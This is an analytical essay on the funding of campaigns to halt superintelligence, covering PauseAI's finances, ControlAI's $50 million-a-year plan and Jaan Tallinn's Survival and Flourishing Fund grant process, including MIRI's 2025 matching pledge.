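Another argument is that only a movement that already has organisers, members and contacts could take advantage of a crisis. PauseAI Global expects a treaty to follow some shocking event that, for a few weeks, would make politicians willing to do things they had thought impossible. Some activists apply the same reasoning to a crash in the AI industry, when companies would be weak and protest groups would need money at once. They would rather give start-up funds to many groups now, including groups that disagree with each other, partly to keep resistance to AI from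 becoming a left-wing or right-wing cause. PauseAI Global would not go that far. It is wary of general anti-AI campaigns and refuses to ally with anyone it expects to encourage violence.

PauseAI also stresses in its appeals how much it has done with little money. This is true, but its budget leaves out most of the labour. Fournes worked full-time for two years without pay, and chapters in several countries ran for long periods on volunteers alone. Donations for organisers' salaries pay for work the movement used to get free, so results per dollar will probably fall as it hires. At $3.5 million a year, PauseAI Global would spend almost six times as much in one year as it did in its first three years combined.

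### Objections to funding them

Some people in AI safety doubt that public opinion has much influence on whether governments halt or pause AI. PauseAI Global itself gives them some support by pointing out that governments restricted human cloning without a strong popular movement. It argues that cloning was easier to restrict because nobody was making a fortune from it, whereas companies and governments have enormous incentives to continue with AI, and it would take organised voters to outweigh them. That seems right, but it also means that the movement would have to be far stronger than any that earlier bans required.

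The second doubt is that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, and mass movements usually take longer to build. PauseAI Global answers that it already has groups in more than 15 countries and that around 200 people apply to volunteer every month. Newcomers arrive faster than the federation as a whole can take them in, though some chapters have room. This is good evidence that money would let it grow. But its largest march drew 300 people, too few voters for a national politician to pay much attention to, and some of them were brought by groups that care about present-day harms from AI and not about extinction.

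A bigger movement could also do damage. It might turn against technology in general, take sides in party politics, or attract people who use violence, and the public might then associate all AI safety work with them. To prevent this, PauseAI Global has chapters adopt a charter and a code of conduct, and lets them use the PauseAI name under a licence it can revoke. It is also taking control of the chapters' web domains, social media accounts and other shared tools, but had not finished by mid-2026.

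These rules do not settle the argument about PauseAI US, which shares the PauseAI name but has its own leadership. PauseAI Global said in a single line of its appeal that the American group was a distinct entity with a different team and approach. One reader objected that nobody could evaluate PauseAI Global without understanding what PauseAI US had done, and that an organisation asking for money should be more candid about the two groups' shared history. A PauseAI Global staff member replied that the post was already very long and that including PauseAI US would blur the distinction between them. The staff member said a fuller account would come, but the reader did not expect one.

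The reader had a point, because the two groups developed together and the public can't easily tell them apart. Whatever their legal status, the behaviour of one affects what people think of the other. PauseAI Global's email breaking with the American leadership, also in 2026, made its position clearer to donors but didn't change the name the groups share. FLI has given money to both.

PauseAI Global also admits that it could take money or attention away from something better. It promises to watch for this and to shrink, merge or hand work to others if trusted advisers thought the money would do more good elsewhere. It hopes to find donors who would not otherwise have given to AI safety. But its 2026 appeal appeared on the EA Forum and LessWrong, where most readers with money to give have already heard from several other AI safety groups. The fees that PauseAI France collects from its members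 are more likely to come from people who would not otherwise have funded AI safety.

### Scarcity and dependence

PauseAI Global's money was due to run out in October 2026. The following month, Vael Gates (2026) appealed on behalf of grassroots groups in general in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*. Gates used to work full-time in this kind of advocacy and founded Humans in Control. The post consists mostly of summaries, most of which the groups wrote themselves. Nobody has independently verified their claims, so the collection is more like a set of funding applications than a survey of the field.

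Gates thinks grassroots advocacy and advocacy through the media are arguably the most underfunded areas in AI safety. The shortage affects both 501(c)(3) charities and the 501(c)(4) groups that may lobby freely. Gates adds that this is not common knowledge. Donors may all hold back because they assume somebody else is already paying for the protests.

In the post, Gates argues for larger sums and would like to see new funding within weeks rather than months. Gates thinks people probably have only a short time left in which they can slow AI down. Donors need time to move money, groups need time to turn it into staff and events, and organising is slow even then.

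More unusually, Gates claims that a constant lack of money can give these groups a "scarcity mindset", so that they fail to act when they could have been ambitious. If so, a donor can't judge what a group would do with $1 million by what it did with $200,000. The idea is plausible, but it is convenient for applicants, who can use it to present a thin record as a reason to give. PauseAI Global does not look especially timid. When it had a few months' money left, it was running a campaign across several countries and asking for more than ten times its average budget. Scarcity has affected PauseAI UK differently, by making it accept a degree of secrecy that its director dislikes.

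A single large grant can relieve financial pressure and later renew it. FLI's money seems to have allowed PauseAI Global to hire professionals, whose salaries pushed the amount it must raise each year well above what its other donors have given. If neither FLI nor a similar funder gives again, the organisation can't return to its old budget without losing the people it hired. PauseAI US faced a similar problem in 2024, when one decision at SFF left it with a few weeks to find new support.

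Relying on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) probably puts less pressure on PauseAI's message than relying on most other large donors would, because FLI campaigns for much the same things. FLI also refuses donations from big technology companies, so those companies have no obvious way to influence PauseAI through it. The bigger problem is how the funding looks. PauseAI asks politicians to treat it as the voice of concerned citizens, and an opponent could point out that a single foundation supplied most of its money. PauseAI can answer that its volunteers are real and mostly unpaid, which is also how Miller defends the British group.

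Volunteers have no say in whether the next grant arrives. One reader of the 2026 appeal asked how PauseAI Global was telling local organisers, who were giving their time to something that might lose its support, that the central office had money only until October. Most chapters run their own affairs and could carry on without a head office, at least for a while. But PauseAI Global is taking over their domains, accounts and software to stop the movement from drifting, so more of their work will depend on an office that may have only a few months' money.

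## How ControlAI raises money and what it says $50 million a year would buy

ControlAI seeks far more money than the PauseAI groups, from far fewer people. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (April 2026), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour set out what ControlAI would do with $50 million a year, which is about six times MIRI's 2026 budget and 250 times PauseAI Global's average annual spending. They invited individuals considering gifts of $100,000 or more to get in touch, and said ControlAI was not set up to take smaller ones.

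### What is known about its donors

The plan names no donors and gives no figure for ControlAI's current budget. Germany requires lobby groups to declare large gifts, and its parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026) shows that ControlAI's American arm received between €110,001 and €120,000 in gifts from February to December 2025. All or nearly all of this came from Secure Future Research, for general purposes. The entry has no further details about Secure Future Research, so the name could stand for one wealthy person or for a group that collects money from many people.

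The gift was worth roughly $130,000, too little to fund all of ControlAI. The organisation had nearly 15 employees and would like to pay its public awareness staff $100,000 to $200,000, only slightly more than it pays now. At those rates, 15 people would cost $1.5 million to $3 million a year, before any advertising. Most of ControlAI's 2025 income therefore probably went to its British company.

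Company and tax filings are unlikely to identify the other donors. British companies have to file accounts, but small ones can leave out their income and none has to list its donors. The public copy of an American 501(c)(4)'s tax return shows its total income but not its donors' names. Outsiders mostly learn who funds such a group when a donor publishes its grants or a foreign lobbying law requires disclosure.

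Jaan Tallinn, the obvious candidate among large donors, does not appear to have funded ControlAI in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, his main channel for giving. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists more than 80 grant recipients, including MIRI but not ControlAI. This is weak evidence, because the list covers only "most" of the year's recommendations and Tallinn can also give directly.

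ControlAI has close personal links to Conjecture, an AI company in London. Gabriel Alfour, one of the plan's three authors, co-founded Conjecture with Connor Leahy, who is now ControlAI's US director. Miotti worked on policy at Conjecture before starting ControlAI in October 2023. Because an AI company could have a commercial interest in how governments regulate its larger competitors, these links are a reason to ask whether Conjecture has paid for any of the campaign, but they do not show that it has.

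ControlAI's earliest donors may not have been funding a campaign for a ban on superintelligence. One of the three campaigns it ran between October 2023 and mid-2024 opposed deepfakes. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI* names two outside lobbyists, both former congressional aides, and three bills, two of them specifically about deepfakes. ControlAI has worked only on extinction risk since the end of 2024.

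ControlAI still uses outside help. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) records that a freelance adviser registered in March 2026 to tell German lawmakers and officials about superintelligence on behalf of ControlAI's American arm. He had received nothing from that arm in 2025. ControlAI's own German entry was last updated in November 2026, but its figures stop at the end of 2025, so they would not yet include a gift made in response to the April plan.

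### Large gifts only

Gifts to ControlAI's American and British arms aren't tax-deductible, so giving to ControlAI costs a wealthy donor more than giving the same amount to MIRI. Miotti and colleagues ask people not to give if the gift would significantly affect their finances. They would rather be introduced to major donors by people those donors trust than send cold emails. They suggest that anyone who can't give $100,000 apply for a job at ControlAI or tell a friend about the openings.

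Raising $50 million a year would take 500 annual gifts of $100,000. MIRI's 2025 fundraiser drew about 350 donors, whose tax-deductible gifts averaged about $5,000. ControlAI is therefore unlikely to reach its target through many donors who each give the $100,000 minimum. It would need a few who are able and willing to give millions of dollars every year.

ControlAI loses relatively little money by turning small donors away. It has 180,000 email subscribers, whom it asks to write to lawmakers. If one in a hundred gave $100, it would raise $180,000, which is less than 0.4% of $50 million and might cover one salary. But more small donors would give ControlAI some protection if a major donor left, and would let it tell politicians that its supporters pay for its work.

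With $500 million a year, ControlAI would also fund other organisations. Miotti and colleagues would like to support ones that take different approaches, provided they are honest about superintelligence and respect democracy. Other halt campaigns would be likely recipients. But $500 million is about as much as philanthropists gave to the entire AI safety field in 2024, and even $50 million would be roughly 7% to 11% of that total.

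### What the money would pay for

ControlAI assumes that a government's executive branch, which negotiates treaties, seldom takes a bold position by itself. Ministers and officials respond to colleagues, lawmakers, the media and voters, and would have to hear about extinction from many of them before accepting the economic and military costs of a ban. ControlAI thinks this hasn't happened mainly because nobody has told them plainly. It would therefore spend most of its budget on telling people, through private briefings or advertising.

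| | $50 million a year | $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates who brief Congress | About 18 | Two or three times as many, with better contacts |
| Advertising team | About 6 people, at $100,000 to $200,000 each | About 20 people, at $200,000 to $400,000 each |
| Outreach to journalists, academics, religious leaders and others | One team for English-speaking countries | Separate teams for the main groups, and work in other regions |
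| ControlAI's estimate of the chance of a ban | About 10% | About 30% |

The smaller budget would also pay for about six people to approach state legislators. ControlAI would more than triple its work in Britain, and its work in every other G7 country and in the EU's institutions would match what it does in Britain now. It would hire policy researchers and parliamentary lawyers to draft bills for each legal system, and organisers to help local groups of supporters. Another $5 million would put at least one advocate in many other countries.

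The plan has no full budget, so the $50 million total is hard to check. Advertising space would cost $16 million. The 24 people working on Congress and state legislators would cost at most $8.4 million, the total if all of them earned the $350,000 that ControlAI has in mind for senior staff. The advertising team would add about $1 million. That leaves roughly half of the $50 million for everything else. Miotti and colleagues call the total a very rough estimate and think the true figure could be from $30 million to $80 million.

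Most of the next $450 million would go to advertising and higher salaries. Congress has only 535 members, so ControlAI could soon have as many advocates there as it could use, but it could keep buying advertisements almost indefinitely.

### The advertising estimate

Miotti and colleagues assume that showing a YouTube advertisement a thousand times typically costs about $9, with a range of $3 to $23. At those prices, $16 million would buy between about 0.7 billion views (at $23) and about 5.3 billion (at $3), which agrees with their figures. The United States has about 267 million adults.

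| Price per thousand views | Views for $16 million | Views per US adult | Views per US adult if the US share is $9.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $23 | 0.70 billion | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| $9 | 1.78 billion | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| $3 | 5.33 billion | 20.0 | 12.0 |

ControlAI predicts that every American adult could see its advertisements at least about three times. It could instead show them about 30 times to a tenth of adults, or about 60 times to a twentieth. These figures assume 800 million views, slightly more than $16 million would buy at the highest price.

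The last column is there because ControlAI assumes that 60% of its advertising money would go to the United States but doesn't make clear whether the $16 million is that 60% or the worldwide total. If it is the American share, advertising would cost almost $27 million worldwide, more than half of the budget. If it is the total, only $9.6 million is left for the United States, which at the highest price is too little to reach every adult three times as promised.

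The more modest claim, that a sizeable minority would remember the message, is better supported. ControlAI thinks people have to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. It has two messages, that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that governments should prohibit it, so each person would need 14 to 20 views. Even $9.6 million at the highest price would buy enough views to reach 21 to 30 million people that often, or roughly a tenth of American adults.

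This assumes that ControlAI could spread views of its message evenly over the people it chose and that they would pay attention. The rule of seven to ten views comes from selling products. ControlAI also expects a message to keep having an effect after the same person has seen it dozens of times, but acknowledges that no academic research supports this.

The claims about the larger budget are less convincing. ControlAI says that with $500 million to $1 billion a year it could reach each American at least a dozen times, even if spending 30 times as much on advertising brought only four times as many views. But advertising at 30 times $16 million would cost $480 million, leaving only $20 million of a $500 million budget for the advocates, researchers and organisers in every country. The pessimistic calculation therefore works only towards the top of the range.

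ControlAI also expects its advertisements to produce active supporters. It would use the $50 million budget to grow from 180,000 subscribers to 2 million within a year, about an elevenfold increase, while views would rise about tenfold from the current 200 million. The estimate depends on people who see a paid advertisement signing up about as readily as those ControlAI has already reached, some of whom found it without advertising.

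About 2% of subscribers act when ControlAI emails them a request. If that rate held, an email to 2 million people would produce 40,000 messages to lawmakers, or about 90 for each seat in the House of Representatives. ControlAI is confident only that the rate won't fall tenfold, and a fall that large would leave about nine messages per seat. This is presumably why it would concentrate on a few states, such as presidential swing states.

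### Paying video creators

ControlAI already spends some money getting other people to talk about superintelligence. It reports 14 collaborations with online creators, including the science presenter Hank Green and the animation channel Rational Animations. ControlAI paid for only some of these, and it does not say which ones or how much they cost. Its outreach to journalists has contributed to 22 articles and other media pieces in outlets such as TIME and The Guardian.

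ControlAI spends money this way because most people rely on someone they trust to tell them which complicated issues matter. A creator with a loyal audience may persuade them more easily than an advertisement from an organisation they have never heard of. Payment can weaken that effect, because viewers who learn about it may trust the creator less. It also makes the 14 collaborations harder to use as evidence of support, because the total includes both creators who accepted a fee and those who volunteered to discuss extinction, and the volunteers have shown more conviction.

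### The results offered to donors

By April 2026 ControlAI had held over 300 meetings with lawmakers, and it cites several national results as evidence that more money would produce more such results. About 110 British lawmakers, roughly half of those it had briefed, had backed its campaign statement. It counts 21 times that British lawmakers publicly mentioned extinction risk or preventing superintelligence after a briefing. It also claims credit for two House of Lords debates, and it helped submit an amendment that would have created emergency shutdown powers for AI.

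In Canada, one ControlAI employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. If all 89 sit in the federal Parliament, they make up about a fifth of its members. Several parliamentary hearings followed. In the United States, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress in person over five months, with roughly one employee doing this work for most of that time.

These numbers are impressive for such a small team. They support ControlAI's claim that lawmakers will listen to an unfamiliar argument about extinction, and they make it more believable that new employees could repeat the work. ControlAI gives its staff a specific number to increase, such as signatures or public declarations, and says even a recent graduate can learn to do this. It contrasts this method with MIRI's book, which helped spread the argument but isn't something Yudkowsky and Soares can produce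 every week.

The British signatures are weaker evidence of support for a treaty than they appear. Lawmakers who sign the statement agree that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, but they ask the government only to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A lawmaker could sign it and still oppose an international ban. ControlAI's Canadian statement is a better test of support because its signatories ask the government to negotiate a prohibition. However, the April plan does not specify how many of the 89 Canadians signed that statement or how many of the 18 members of Congress support the campaign.

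A debate or hearing shows that a parliament has discussed the subject, but not what its members concluded. ControlAI names eight witnesses from the Canadian hearings, including three of its own staff and three people from MIRI and FLI. The committees were willing to listen to the case for a halt, but the hearings are poor evidence that anyone outside the campaigns had come to agree with it.

The count of public declarations is stricter, because a politician has to mention extinction or superintelligence specifically. But some of those politicians might have said the same thing without a briefing. AI became a bigger political subject in these years for many other reasons, and lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably already more interested than their colleagues. Donors could better judge what the meetings achieved by comparing lawmakers who were briefed early with similar ones who were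 briefed later.

The American figures also make the planned expansion look optimistic. One employee met 18 members of Congress in five months, or 3.6 a month. At that rate, 18 employees would need a little over eight months to meet all 535 members, whereas ControlAI estimates three to six. To meet that estimate, each new employee would have to work 1.4 to 2.8 times as fast as the first, even though the most willing members have probably met ControlAI already. Asked about this, ControlAI replied that new employees would do at least as well as earlier ones had at the same stage, because they would start with a better briefing and a list of existing supporters. That happened when it expanded from Britain to Canada, but access to Congress is much harder to get. Miotti and colleagues admit that their advocates might spend much of their time with staff instead of members.

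Politicians who become convinced that superintelligence is possible might also race to control it as a powerful weapon. One critic of the plan expected this, pointing out that early warnings about AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. ControlAI replied that the founders of AI companies were doing what entrepreneurs and researchers normally do, while democratic governments tend to be more cautious because they spread decisions over many people. The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to both views, since governments built them first and negotiated limits afterwards. The campaigners think there may be no chance to negotiate limits after superintelligence is built.

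ControlAI's figures so far cover support among legislators and the public. They don't cover executive officials, who would negotiate a ban and whom ControlAI plans to approach, or China. The plan concentrates on G7 countries because ControlAI is confident that democratic pressure can influence them. An effective ban would then depend on these governments persuading China to join, or being strong enough to stop it from building superintelligence if it refused.

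### Where the 10% comes from

Taken at face value, a 10% chance for $50 million a year works out at $5 million a year per percentage point. The next 20 points would cost another $450 million a year, or $22.5 million each, four and a half times as much. If the smaller budget could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million, the first ten points would cost $3 million to $8 million each.

An extra $5 million a year by itself probably wouldn't raise the chance of success by a full percentage point, because ControlAI presents $50 million as roughly the level at which it would have a real chance at all. The estimate is for success within "the next few years", and ControlAI may have to raise that amount every year. Over three years the total would be $150 million, or $15 million for each of the first ten percentage points. Some small part of the 10% chance may also exist without ControlAI, since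 other groups and governments could bring about a ban.

The main argument for such a low price is that a campaign against extinction should face less organised opposition, because almost nobody wants to die. Abortion campaigns cost about $400 million in the United States in 2024, by ControlAI's figures, because each side had to outspend the other. ControlAI's own examples don't support its claim that $50 million is "at least an order of magnitude smaller" than campaigns on other major issues. The abortion campaigns cost eight times as much. The campaigns over marijuana legalisation (about $185 million) and Proposition 22, a Californian measure on the employment status of app-based drivers (about $220 million), each cost around four times as much.

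The argument also assumes that the two sides would agree on the danger. Someone who opposes extinction as much as ControlAI does may still think that superintelligence is far off, or that companies will learn to control it. AI companies and their investors have a lot of money at stake and could pay to spread those views. ControlAI expects that it would be harder to confuse the public about an issue this simple, but it hasn't yet run a campaign large enough to provoke a well-funded response.

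Miotti and colleagues concede in a footnote that they produced the probabilities "mostly by gut feeling". They list six conditions that they considered:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while it grows very fast.
2. The lower ends of its practical estimates, such as views per dollar, turn out to be right.
3. Its approach works at $50 million a year, and it can go on raising that much if a ban takes longer.
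4. Extinction risk becomes one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
5. Governments that support a ban understand the danger well enough to choose measures that would work.
6. The major powers, including the United States and China, join and enforce a ban, or the countries that do join can deter the rest.

All six conditions have to hold. If they were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 68%, given that the earlier ones had held, for the combined probability to be 10%. At 50% each, it would be only 1.6%. The last condition seems much harder to meet than the first, and many AI safety funders doubt that it is achievable at all. The list is useful because donors can put in different numbers, and small changes to them change the result a lot.

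The plan's original title promised a 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year, which one reader called clickbait. He thought the plan itself was reasonable but found no explanation of why the larger budget should give a 30% chance rather than 3% or 0.3%. He also asked what record of accurate forecasts would justify trusting the authors. Other readers replied that people who worry about AI often state a gut feeling as a number, and that this at least shows how confident the author is. One defender doubted that forecasting skill has much to do with running a nonprofit, and thought that demanding a record would mostly protect the status quo. The critic answered that he would accept something much simpler, such as annual reports showing that ControlAI's forecasts of its own costs and results had usually come true.

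One of the plan's authors explained that two of them had guessed separately and both arrived at figures near 10% and 30%. He had first tried to estimate each condition, but stopped because people can make such a total as low as they like by adding steps. He instead used his overall impression, which had dropped slightly by then. ControlAI changed the title, and the critic withdrew his vote against the post.

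The author's worry about adding steps is legitimate, but it doesn't help a donor tell 10% from 1%. Two colleagues who run the same campaign have mostly the same information and the same reasons for hope, so their agreement adds little. ControlAI could also meet the critic's request fairly cheaply. Before anyone gave it $50 million, it could predict how many members of Congress five new advocates would meet in six months and how many would publicly support a ban, then publish the results. At the $350,000 a year it would pay senior staff, those advocates would cost less than $900,000 for the six months.

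## How Jaan Tallinn's grants are decided

Jaan Tallinn has publicly supported both a pause and a ban on superintelligence, but he leaves most of the work of choosing grants to a panel of evaluators. According to SFF's published lists, less than 1% of the money SFF recommended in late 2023 and in 2024 went to halt campaigns. In 2025 the share was 4.7%, all of it for MIRI.

### Tallinn's views and giving

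Before Skype, Tallinn co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa. He later helped found FLI and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. By 2026 he had helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through SFF, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026).

Tallinn signed FLI's March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and its October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to doc.surf's *Jaan Tallinn*. In May 2023 he also signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That signature is weaker evidence of his view on a halt, because the heads of leading AI companies signed it too.

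Tallinn's published giving priorities have included certification for data centres, speed limits on AI, committees that could veto the training of new systems, and a global off-switch. The off-switch would presumably need an international agreement. The other measures could let development continue under supervision, so a group could fit his priorities without campaigning for a halt. One objection to veto committees is that they would achieve little until outsiders could put real pressure on AI companies. PauseAI wants money to build that pressure.

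*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020) set a minimum level for his giving from 2020 to 2024. The minimum for 2024, which depended on the price of a cryptocurrency, was $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that he gave $51 million in grants. A reader asked whether he had a plan for giving away the rest of his money in case powerful AI arrived soon. He said he did not, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wouldn't be obvious what to spend it on.

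SFF's published rounds show only part of Tallinn's giving. Its two 2024 rounds came to about $24 million, less than half of the $51 million, though he may have counted some grants in a different year. He can also give directly, and since 2024 SFF has had an Initiative Committee that makes grants nobody applied for.

### The S-Process

SFF calls its method of dividing money the S-Process. The S stands for "simulation", because evaluators and funder can see what the software would do with their figures and then change them. A round works roughly like this:

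1. Each evaluator, whom SFF calls a Recommender, estimates how much good another dollar would do at each group. The estimate usually falls as the group gets more money.
2. Tallinn enters figures of the same kind for the evaluators, which express how much he wants to defer to each of them.
3. The software lets the evaluators take turns. On each turn it assigns a small sum to the group where that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good. In the second round of 2021 the sum was $1,000.
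4. The evaluators discuss their most important disagreements and revise their figures until the last meeting.
5. Tallinn makes final adjustments. He remains free to fund groups that the process did not recommend.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben have $100,000 to divide between a group that campaigns for a treaty and a group that tests AI models. They score how much good each extra $1,000 would do, and their scores for each group fall steadily to zero as it gets more money.

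| | Treaty group | Testing group |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Starts at 5, reaches 0 at $100,000 | Starts at 2, reaches 0 at $200,000 |
| Ben | Always 0 | Starts at 10, reaches 0 at $200,000 |

Suppose the funder trusts them equally, so each directs $50,000. Ana gives all of hers to the treaty group, because her score for it never drops below 2.5 and her score for the testing group never exceeds 2. Ben gives all of his to the testing group, so each group gets $50,000.

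If the software averaged their scores instead, the treaty group would get nothing. Its average score would start at 2.5, while the testing group's would start at 6 and still be 3 after receiving the whole $100,000.

The split also depends on how much the funder trusts Ana and Ben. If Ana directed $80,000 and Ben $20,000, the treaty group would receive about $67,000. Once it had $64,000, Ana would think another $1,000 would do equal good at either group. She would then divide her last $16,000 to keep her two scores equal, giving about $13,000 to the testing group and less than $3,000 to the treaty group.

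The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) designed the system to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. This should help campaigns for a halt, because people in AI safety disagree strongly about them. It also lets one enthusiastic evaluator with poor judgement get a bad project funded. As a partial check, evaluators can publicly disown a recommendation, which SFF then marks with an asterisk. In 2024 and 2025, no evaluator disowned a recommendation to fund MIRI.

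The method can also reward applicants for asking for a lot. In the 2021 version, evaluators entered the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them. A group that could explain only how it would spend $100,000 was likely to get less than that, because evaluators would assign almost no value to the last few thousand dollars. If it described a use for $200,000, it had a better chance of getting the $100,000 it needed. Small volunteer groups are probably worse than professional groups at writing such plans.

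### Speculation grants

A full round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a group that is running out of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) therefore gives about 40 people, called Speculators, budgets of Tallinn's money for faster grants. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, these budgets totalled about $20 million in early 2025, up from $4 million when the programme began.

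A speculation grant is an advance on whatever the main round recommends. If a group gets $50,000 early and the evaluators later recommend $80,000, it receives another $30,000. If they recommend $20,000 or nothing, it keeps the $50,000. Only groups with a speculation grant are guaranteed consideration in the main round, although an evaluator can occasionally add a group without one.

The programme gives Speculators a reason to predict what the evaluators will like. SFF subtracts each grant from the Speculator's budget and, after the next main round, adds back an amount that depends on how highly the evaluators valued the grant. In SFF's example, a Speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant. The evaluators judge it equal in value to $33,000 spent on the round's best use of money. Tallinn has decided to expand the programme and pays back three times that value, or $99,000, so the budget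 rises to $249,000.

A Speculator who backs unpopular groups will usually see their budget shrink. Speculators gave PauseAI US several grants in 2024, but the main round then recommended nothing for it, so they presumably recovered little of that budget. They could still make similar grants with whatever they had left, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund leaves that choice to them. Its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warned that speculation grants reflect individual judgements and may not match the fund's long-term vision.

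### MIRI's share of the 2025 round

In 2025, twelve evaluators recommended $34.33 million in grants, more than the $10 million to $20 million SFF had expected. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about 86% went to AI work and 7% to biosecurity. MIRI's $1,607,000 was the third-largest recommendation, after those for the AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, and the AI Policy Institute.

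SFF divided the evaluators into a Main Track of six people and two specialised tracks, Freedom and Fairness, of three people each. Every evaluator could recommend money for any eligible applicant. SFF also added a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which used the average of everyone's scores.

| Evaluators | Total recommended | For MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $14.97 million | $46,000 |
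| Freedom Track | $13.99 million | $1,561,000 |
| Fairness Track | $1.80 million | $0 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $3.58 million | $0 |

Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, MIRI's chief executive and president, were two of the six Main Track evaluators. Whether this compromised the grant depends partly on SFF's rules for conflicts of interest. In the second round of 2021, evaluators declared their conflicts at the start and the panel voted on them. An evaluator with a conflict could not direct money to the applicant and could join the discussion only to answer questions about it. SFF also excludes a Speculator's own scores when it works out how much a past speculation grant was worth.

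SFF's 2025 announcement did not state its conflict rules, but the figures are what one would expect if the 2021 rules still applied. The track that included MIRI's two leaders gave 0.3% of its money to MIRI. The Freedom Track supplied 97% of MIRI's total. Two of its three members, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI ethics researcher Nell Watson, do not work for MIRI, and the third has stayed anonymous.

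A recusal cannot remove every indirect effect. If Bourgon and Soares funded other groups that the Freedom Track evaluators also liked, those evaluators would have had more money left for MIRI, even if nobody intended this. Soares and Yudkowsky are also Speculators, and MIRI received a $215,000 speculation grant that counted towards its total. SFF does not name the Speculator behind each grant, so outsiders can't tell whether either of them was involved in that one.

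MIRI also benefited from Tallinn's decision to rely heavily on the Freedom Track. SFF had expected that track to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but it ended up with about $14 million. If it had directed only $4 million and given MIRI the same share, it would have recommended about $450,000 for MIRI.

The zero from the Synthetic Mean Recommender indicates that the average evaluator was less enthusiastic. If the software counted Bourgon and Soares as giving MIRI no score, that would have lowered MIRI's average by about a sixth at most, assuming they would otherwise have scored it like everyone else. Like the treaty group in the invented example, MIRI therefore seems to have had a few strong supporters and many evaluators who preferred to fund something else.

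The Freedom Track's name explains little about why the grant was made. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes the track as looking for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, including in governments, yet MIRI's draft agreement would give governments extensive powers over chips and research. Evaluators might think that superintelligence threatens freedom even more, or they might have ignored the theme. SFF noted that evaluators in 2025 often funded applications from outside their own track.

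The same evaluators also supported conventional policy research. RAND, a large research organisation that advises the US government, received $1,022,000 for its Technology and Security Policy Center, $749,000 of it from the Freedom Track. The Centre for the Governance of AI received $756,000. Evaluators gave large sums to groups with very different policy views, and nothing in the list suggests a preference for halt campaigns.

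The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists only $54,000 for MIRI a year earlier, all of it also from the Freedom Track. Mowshowitz and Watson were on the track both years. Its total grew about fourfold between the two rounds, which by itself would have raised MIRI's grant to about $230,000. MIRI's shrinking savings probably explain some of the remaining increase, since another dollar would do more for it in 2025 than in 2024. MIRI was also willing to take the money as a matching pledge.

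### Matching pledges

In a matching pledge, Tallinn promises to give a charity money in proportion to what it raises from others before a deadline, up to a limit. SFF introduced these pledges in 2025. Tallinn called them an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million, or 28%, of the recommendations in that year's round.

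Applicants choose the matching rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each dollar they raise elsewhere. MIRI chose a one-to-one match. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose the lowest rate, so it would have to raise almost $2.8 million to claim its full $696,000.

Groups that accept a match get a higher score in the S-Process, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. The software first calculates how much good SFF's money would do at the group by itself. It then adds the good that outside donations attributed to the match would do, allowing for the chance that the group won't raise the full amount. It divides this total by the first figure to get a "leverage multiplier", which it applies to every evaluator's scores for that group.

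In the invented example, Ana's scores make the first $50,000 for the treaty group worth 187.5 points and the first $100,000 worth 250. If the group took its $50,000 as a one-for-one match and was certain to raise the other $50,000, the multiplier would be 250 divided by 187.5, or about 1.33. Ana's starting score for the group would rise from 5 to almost 6.7. A lower matching rate increases the score more, because the group has to raise more outside money for each SFF dollar.

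SFF's table lists MIRI's money as a $1,392,000 matching pledge, the largest of the 29 SFF made that year, and the $215,000 speculation grant. But MIRI told its donors that SFF would match the first $1.6 million. These descriptions could both be right, because the $215,000 may have been part of the $880,000 in speculation grants from that round that SFF held back until recipients met matching conditions.

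Donors have argued about whether such matches are "counterfactual", meaning that the charity would not get the matching money without their gifts. Any part of the pledge that MIRI failed to claim would have gone back to Tallinn. But if other donors were going to give enough to claim all of it, one more gift would not bring MIRI any more of Tallinn's money. Nobody could know in advance whether they would. In mid-December MIRI seemed likely to miss most of the match, so a donor at that point had good reason to think their gift would be doubled. MIRI eventually claimed the full amount.

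SFF counts a donation whether or not the match caused it, even if the donor had promised it before SFF announced the match or had never heard of the match. Donations from foundations and companies also count. SFF excludes money from Tallinn and from organisations he funds, and lets applicants leave out their regular large donors if they want to use the match to find new ones. These rules are reasonable, since nobody can prove why a donor gave, but they make the amount matched an upper limit on the new money the match attracted.

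A part-time SFF employee guessed that SFF would have given MIRI less without the match, "but not a lot less". If that is right, the match mainly made MIRI raise money from other donors to get a grant it would mostly have received anyway.

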